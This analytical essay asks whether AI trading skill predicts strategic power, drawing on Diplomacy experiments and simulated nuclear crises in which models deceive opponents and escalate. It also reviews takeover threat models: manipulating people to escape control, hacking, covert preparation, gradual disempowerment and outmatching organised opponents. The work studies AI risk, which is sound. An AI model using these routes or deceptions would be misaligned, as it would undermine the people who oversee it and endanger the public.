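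Barak and Edelman also consider whether companies would do better with cleverer executives. They find this implausible because chief executives are paid so much that companies have a strong incentive to choose well. But companies can keep a bad chief executive for years even when investors know the executive is bad, as in Yudkowsky's example, so their hiring may be inefficient too. For every large-company chief executive, Adams and colleagues counted more than 100 men in lower management with a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. They suggest that knowing the right people early in life, or getting a valuable internship by luck, may start a career that a more talented outsider can't catch up with.

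Intelligence might also make people better at a job without helping them to get it. To check, the researchers followed executives who had run more than one company and estimated what each one changed at every company. The three traits explained only 2% to 3% of the differences between executives in these changes. Executives with higher intelligence scores borrowed more and bought more companies, but their companies had slightly lower operating returns. The researchers suspect that struggling companies may look for more intelligent leaders, which would make intelligence look harmful when it isn't.

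Company performance may hide an executive's talent, much as a fund's growth hides a manager's. If the largest companies hire the best executives and pay them what they are worth, the owners may see no better returns than anyone else. Even a tiny improvement can justify high pay, since raising the value of a 100 billion kronor company by 0.1% adds 100 million kronor. But in the economic model Adams and colleagues cite for this point, a company that got a far better executive at no extra cost would improve only slightly, which supports the sceptics.

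For a takeover, winning power matters more than governing well, so who gets into office may be more relevant than how they perform there. Barak and Edelman's figures are useful evidence that human institutions don't simply promote the cleverest people. The figures are weaker evidence about contenders who don't need a board or an electorate to choose them.

The human evidence also gives little support for using trading as a proxy for leadership. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.3 with success in both trading and leadership, and nothing else links the two. Success in trading would then correlate with success in leadership at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so knowing that a person trades badly would tell us almost nothing about how they would do in politics.

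### Language models in Diplomacy

Games let researchers directly observe AI systems competing for power. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. Between moves, they negotiate in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so they can break any promise they made. To win, a player must capture 18 of the 34 supply centres, which is very difficult without allies.

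Meta's Cicero, an early landmark, played the board game Diplomacy using a language model to write messages and a separate program to predict the other players' moves and plan its own. Meta reported in 2022 that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

We can't infer from Cicero's success how persuasive it was. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, notes that earlier programs already played versions of Diplomacy without communication at a superhuman level. A player with excellent tactics could win many games while negotiating only well enough to avoid making everyone an enemy.

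Later researchers have tried to separate tactical skill from negotiation. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to play Diplomacy without messages. The model controlled one power while copies of an opposing program controlled the other six. In games against earlier programs, it won 22.3% of the time, survived without winning in 50.3% and lost all its territory in 27.4%. Seven equal players would each win at most one game in seven, or about 14%. This is good evidence of tactical skill, but without messages the model could form an alliance only through its moves.

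*SPIN-Bench* (2025) ran each arrangement of players twice, once with negotiation and once without. This is a good way to check whether talking helps a model, though the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now very old. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a language model to classify the tactics in human and AI players' messages, then examined how those tactics related to success. It notes that many earlier studies of AI players concentrated on who won and paid little attention to the dialogue.

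*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced a system that lets almost any language model play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. The paper evaluated 16 models, some of which played France in 20 games each against identical opponents. A fairly small model could finish a game for about $1.

Twenty games is still a small sample. A player with a one-in-seven chance of winning would expect about three wins, and would need around six before the result stood out from luck. The researchers get more information out of each game by also giving credit for survival and territory:

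$$\text{score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year in which the player was eliminated, or the last possible year if it survived, and $SC$ is the number of supply centres it held at that point. A winner also gets a bonus for each year left in the game. If years are numbered from 1 and the game is limited to 20, a player eliminated in year 8 scores 8, one that survives with three centres scores 23, and one that wins in year 15 with 18 centres scores 20 + 18 + 5 = 43.

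A cautious player that never threatens to win can therefore get more than half the winner's score. This scoring is reasonable for comparing weak players, but it rewards something quite different from taking control. A gambler that got the winner's score in a third of its games and was eliminated in year 8 of the rest would average about 20, less than the cautious player. Researchers who want to know which model is more likely to seize power would have to look at wins separately.

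### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's study is closer to a struggle in which a threat can decide the outcome. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included disputes over resources, tests of an alliance and threats to a government's survival.

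On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time. There were 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a number for analysis, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models received only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible was told that it was unintended.

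| Model | Games without a deadline (won–lost) | Games with a deadline (won–lost) | All games against other models (won–lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The overall ranking could easily be luck, since a player with an even chance in every game would win at least eight out of 12 about 19% of the time. The reversal between games with and without deadlines is more striking, especially between Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude won all three of their games without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. If those games were coin tosses, a complete reversal in either direction would happen once in 32 times. But such a pattern could have appeared in any of three pairs of models, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have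 caused the change.

The models used deception in different ways. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which gave its opponents a reason to believe it. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini did what it had announced only about half the time overall, so its opponents trusted it less. Payne describes Claude's behaviour as a deliberate strategy. On one turn, Claude explained that its military position was catastrophic, so it was escalating well beyond what it expected its opponent to do.

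Payne's most dramatic example of deception is less convincing. In one game, GPT-5.2 was restrained for 18 turns and then launched a devastating attack on Gemini. Payne argues that it exploited its reputation for restraint. But on the final turn, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, describing its choice as limited to military targets. The simulation's accident rule then turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2's earlier restraint clearly misled Gemini, but it may not have planned to mislead it.

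Good forecasting didn't guarantee success. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponents' actions were wrong by an average of 85 points on the scale, compared with 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Yet in one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 when it took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. Both models had relied on past behaviour that their opponent was about to change, much as a trader might rely on a pattern that suddenly stops working.

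In 21 games, no model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up, from a minor compromise to surrender. At least one side in every game made nuclear threats, and each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. Refusing to concede would be a serious strategic weakness in a real crisis, because two sides can't reach the kind of settlement Fearon describes if neither will give way. The games may have encouraged this refusal, though, because each one ended with a winner and a loser.

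Other studies have also found language models aggressive. Payne reports that in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's own games lack a human comparison. But a model that makes riskier choices than an expert isn't necessarily a better or worse strategist. To find out which is the better strategist, researchers would have to let the two play against each other and see who achieved their aims.

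Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had earlier studied nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player does better by betraying the other, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual betrayal. In Payne's summary, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, which was disastrous among hostile opponents, while Google's Gemini exploited cooperative players and Claude adapted. GPT-5.2's passivity in crises without a deadline looks similar. Such habits may come from how companies train their models to treat users. If so, a poor result could reflect a reluctance to be ruthless rather than an inability to plan, and different training might remove that reluctance. GPT-5.2's results with a deadline suggest that even a different scenario may be enough to remove it.

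Some of the models' apparent personalities may also come from the profiles Payne gave each state, one of which included a leader with a high tolerance for risk. In one game, GPT-5.2 judged Gemini erratic based on its leadership profile.

### How the games compare with trading

Each of these tests includes some features of a struggle for power and leaves out others.

| | Trading | Cicero's Diplomacy games | Diplomacy between AI systems | Payne's nuclear crises |
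|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances | None needed | Essential, and easy to break | Essential, but only through moves if the game has no messages | Part of the story, but only two players |
| Deception | Mostly hiding one's own orders | Through messages and moves | The same, if the game has messages | Announcements need not match actions |
| Coercion | Almost none | Threats and attacks on the board | Threats and attacks on the board | Threats and force, up to nuclear war |
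| Lasting stakes | Real money in live trading, none in replays | None after the game | None after the game | None after the game |
| Human opponents | Yes in live markets, mixed with machines | Yes | No | No |
| Clarity of score | Exact, but very noisy | Clear under the rules | Clear, but dependent on the scoring formula | A clear winner, but few games |
| Main weakness | Permits very few kinds of action | Can't easily separate persuasion from tactics | Success against programs may not carry over to people | 18 games between different models, in scenarios written by one researcher |

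The games test skill at alliances, deception and coercion much better than trading does. If an AI repeatedly won Diplomacy against experienced people by persuading them to act against their own interests, that would be more worrying than a good year in the stock market. Cicero's record is some evidence of this ability. The later games between AI systems are weaker evidence because the systems may share the same blind spots.

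But all the games have rules that nobody can change during play. A Diplomacy player can't bribe the organiser, recruit an eighth player or postpone the next turn. Each game also starts afresh, so someone who betrays an ally to win faces no consequences afterwards, whereas a politician who did the same would have to deal with people who remembered it. Games can therefore make betrayal look more useful than it would be in a long struggle.

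The lack of real stakes can bias the results in either direction. A model that treats a nuclear war as fiction may take risks that it would avoid if lives depended on its choice. People playing a board game online may also be easier to fool than a minister or general with a staff to check what they hear. A model may also carry out a deception in a game that it would refuse to plan in real life, so the game would make it look more dangerous than it is in practice.

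### Testing the same systems in both

To test the proxy directly, researchers could have the same AI systems trade and play strategic games, and see whether the better traders also won more games. Payne's models didn't trade, and Wang's trading agents didn't negotiate or fight, so neither study measured that correlation.

Such a study would be harder than it sounds because trading results contain so much luck. Let $r$ be the true correlation between skill at trading and skill at the games, and let $k_T$ and $k_G$ be the shares of the variation in trading results and game results that come from skill. The correlation that researchers would expect to observe is

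$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\,\sqrt{k_T\,k_G}$$

Suppose that skill accounts for a tenth of the variation in returns over 50 trading days and half of the variation in game results. Even if trading skill and strategic skill were identical ($r = 1$), the observed correlation would be only about 0.22. Researchers would need around 80 models to distinguish that from zero. With 20, they could easily find no correlation and wrongly conclude that trading was a worthless proxy.

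More data from each model would help mainly with the games. To raise skill's share of the variation from half to 80%, researchers would need four times as many games, which is cheap when a game costs about a dollar. To raise it from a tenth to 80% in trading, they would need 36 times as many days, or about seven years of live trading, by which time every model in the study would be obsolete. They could test the models on past market data instead, but only if they could stop the models from using what they learned about those years in training.

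Researchers would also have to decide which games to use. In Payne's tournament, Claude looked like the best strategist without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 looked like the best with one. A trading score that predicted success in games without a deadline might therefore predict failure in games that have one. The choice of market matters too, since the models in LiveTradeBench that did well in shares did no better than the others on Polymarket.

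Finally, a strong correlation might mean only that more capable models are better at most things. Researchers could check this by giving the same models an ordinary reasoning test. If its scores predicted success in the games as well as years of trading results did, researchers would not need the trading results to judge a model's strategic competence.

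## Routes to takeover and the skills each needs

Even if trading results proved that AI systems were poor strategic forecasters, they might not need to be good ones to take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six abilities that an AI might use to take control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the book, summarises what each is for. The last column of the table addresses whether an AI would also have to predict events better than a crowd of informed rivals, as a trader must.

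| Ability | What an AI could use it for | Need to out-predict informed rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | High |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control | Moderate, since it must predict particular people |
| Hacking | Stealing computers and money, escaping human control | Low, except against alert defenders |
| Technology research | Weapons, surveillance, space transport | Low, since experiments settle most questions |
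| Economic productivity | Earning money | Low, since customers pay for useful work |
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable | Low, since tests show whether a change worked |

Of the abilities Bostrom lists, strategizing is the closest to what markets test. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) puts forecasting beside strategic planning when it describes these abilities, and a planner has to predict how opponents will respond. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that can't beat the market probably lacks foresight at that level, at least about prices.

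An AI that manipulates people has to predict individuals, and nobody corrects an isolated official's mistakes the way other traders correct a price. But a failed attempt can expose the AI. Suppose each person it approaches has a 5% chance of helping it and a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that somebody helps before anybody reports it is 5/(5 + 10), or one in three. Better judgement of character would improve those odds, but it is a different skill from predicting Microsoft's earnings better than the market does.

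Hacking and research depend even less on foresight. A pattern in prices disappears once enough traders know about it, but a flaw in a program exists whether or not anyone expects it, and a new alloy stays strong after rivals learn how to make it. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that, in every run they completed, two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a misconfiguration. Still, the result would be just as impressive if both models were bad at trading.

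One ability can also make up for the lack of another. A comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion could get human researchers to improve it. If an AI became much more capable in this way, its old trading record would no longer reflect its abilities.

An AI might acquire some of these abilities without planning a takeover. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, notes that he lists self-improvement and better technology among an AI's superpowers and also expects an AI to value them as means to its goals.

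### Separate routes or a shared last step

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes four ways AI might gain a decisive advantage. Three involve a sudden jump. Somebody might write the right program when there is enough cheap hardware to run millions of copies, machines might design ever faster machines, or an AI might design ever more intelligent successors. In the fourth, people gradually hand more of society's work to AI. Sotala argues that people have to deal with all four routes, because blocking one leaves the others open.

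Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of taking over by out-planning people and a 2% chance by each of three other routes. If the routes are independent, its total chance is

$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.98^3 \approx 9.6\%$$

Evidence that halved the first chance would reduce the total only to 7.8%.

But the routes may all share a last step, in which the AI must out-plan organised opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that the routes together give the AI a 20% chance of reaching a strong position, and that it then out-plans its opponents half the time. Its total chance of takeover is 10%, and evidence that halved its chance of success at the last step would halve the total too. If strategy were only one route among several, the same evidence would lower the total by less.

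### Money from trading and from elsewhere

Trading profits would be useful to an AI seeking power, but even the best are small beside the budgets of large companies and states. In his book on Renaissance, Gregory Zuckerman credits the firm with trading gains of more than $100 billion over three decades. In 2025 alone, Amazon spent more than that on capital investment, much of it for data centres. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $100 billion would fund it for about five days.

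An AI with smaller ambitions would need less money. A $10 billion fund with Medallion's average return before fees would make about $6.6 billion a year, more than the government budget of many small countries. An AI with that income could pay for lobbyists, companies and a lot of computing, so being bad at trading would deprive it of a valuable source of money.

An AI would still have other ways to get money. The same comment on *Superintelligence 8* mentions economic productivity and hacking. An AI could also gain influence over money that somebody else had raised. For example, an AI that handled purchasing for a large ministry could direct more money in a year than Medallion makes.

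Great success at trading might not bring control either. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worries about a trading AI that collects trillions of dollars. Another replies that the world would permanently close its stock markets rather than let one trader dominate them. Price impact would probably stop such an AI from making trillions from small price errors long before markets closed.

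### Handing over authority step by step

People might also hand control to AI without AI ever planning to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the US, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer workers, and most people would have less money to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have little incentive to represent its citizens.

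Each step could seem sensible to whoever takes it. A company might first let an AI choose suppliers, then let it hire staff, and later stop checking its decisions because the checks take too long. If removing human approval raised annual growth from 3% to 5%, the company would be 47% larger after 20 years than an identical rival that kept human approval. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to push out firms that insist on close oversight. The pressure to reduce oversight would be much weaker if Barak and Edelman are right that human executives with AI assistants can nearly match an AI in charge.

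This route requires an AI to be useful and people to trust it with the next task. Kulveit and colleagues expect better predictions of market trends to be one reason for delegating decisions, so bad forecasting would slow the process down. But they also point out two advantages that don't require AI to out-predict anyone: it can work without rest, and companies can copy it for the price of the computing.

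An AI could end up managing a large part of the world's savings without beating the market, much as Vanguard became one of the largest shareholders in most big American companies mainly by selling index funds, which don't try to beat it. Investors trusted Vanguard because its fees were low and it did what it promised, and its holdings gave it votes at thousands of company meetings.

People may be content with such a transfer. It becomes a takeover in the sense used here only if they later want their authority back and can't recover it, perhaps because they can't find enough trained staff. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think a machine will soon do the job.

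Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would be so passive. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it, and that they leave out conflict and organised resistance. People also react to what they expect, so fear of a powerful AI could cause an upheaval before anyone builds it.

This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which humans lose control smoothly, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which might otherwise restrain them. If so, humans with a stake in AI would do much of the political work for it, and the AI would need less strategic skill. Neither paper establishes whether resistance would succeed.

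### Doubts that superior intelligence brings decisive power

Katja Grace's list of counterarguments, published by AI Impacts, questions whether intelligence leads to power. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to other people's accumulated knowledge and to the institutions through which they cooperate.

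We should not expect an AI somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

Grace adds that a person's power depends on what society allows them to do. An AI may have no right to own property or hold office, and its owners will probably keep whatever it earns, including any trading profits. Employers who can't tell what an AI wants may also prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simpler software.

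She also thinks the usual case for AI risk proves too much. Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things no individual could, so the same reasoning would imply that they were about to take over the world. Yet people mostly keep them under control.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a similar doubt from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to humans as a human is to a mouse. Davis asks why it might not be more like an elephant to a mouse, since the large increases in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power.

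Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) attributes human power to thinking combined with inherited culture and technology, as Grace does. But it emphasises that human brains have strict limits on size, energy and signalling speed that machines need not share. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with one another. She also thinks systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over.

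Her Manhattan Project example is therefore convincing for one AI slightly cleverer than a person, but much less convincing for a hundred thousand copies working together. The comparison with corporations has a similar weakness, because employees can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and a company that replaced them with AI would no longer face those restraints.

Grace's doubts are still a better reason than any trading record to expect that a slightly superhuman AI won't suddenly take over. They also weaken the argument from markets, because if power comes mainly from rights and position, a mediocre forecaster in charge of an army's supplies may have far more of it than a brilliant trader.

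### Organised opponents

A sceptic can accept that hacking, research and useful work need little strategic foresight, but still argue that none of them gives an AI control of the world. The owners of a hacked network can disconnect it, and a government can seize a company that has grown too powerful. On this view, an AI must eventually defeat people who know what it is doing and have joined forces against it, probably with help from their own AI systems.

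*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists proposed ways to make an advantage in AI decisive, including new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that leave an enemy unable to retaliate, and automated industries that vastly increase production. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

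In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Their argument is about states, but people who discovered an AI seeking power for itself would have at least as much reason to attack it. The AI would have to judge how much its opponents knew and how long it could safely wait before acting.

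The sceptics are right that strategy matters again here, but an AI wouldn't necessarily need to be the better strategist. Suppose an AI used its resources only 80% as effectively as its opponents but had three times as many. In the contest formula used for battles, it would have 2.4 times their strength, and would win 71% of the time if the exponent $m$ were 1 and 99% if it were 5.

An AI may also seek less than control of the whole world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, suggests that it might turn against its creators to act more freely or to stop a more powerful AI from taking over. He calls the ability to cause a catastrophe for human society a "major strategic advantage". This ability falls short of lasting control, but an AI could use the threat of catastrophe to demand concessions. It would again need strategic skill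 to get people to honour them.

### The scenarios that depend most on planning

Weak strategic forecasting would handicap an AI most if it started with few resources and had to follow a long, secret plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, describes an AI that plans carefully, acquires resources and skills, gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity. The paper adds that greater skill at long-term planning would increase the danger. In Bostrom's version, the AI also prepares covertly, pretending to be friendly. Its plan is robust enough to work in many different circumstances, so it needs less precise forecasts than a coup that depends on a dozen people changing sides on the same night.

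An AI with a large lead in weapons or hacking would need less foresight, though it would still have to use that lead to take control before its opponents recovered. Rapid self-improvement would require strategy mainly at the beginning, while people could still interrupt it. Gradual transfer of authority requires the least strategy, because people would already have given the AI much of what it would otherwise have to win.
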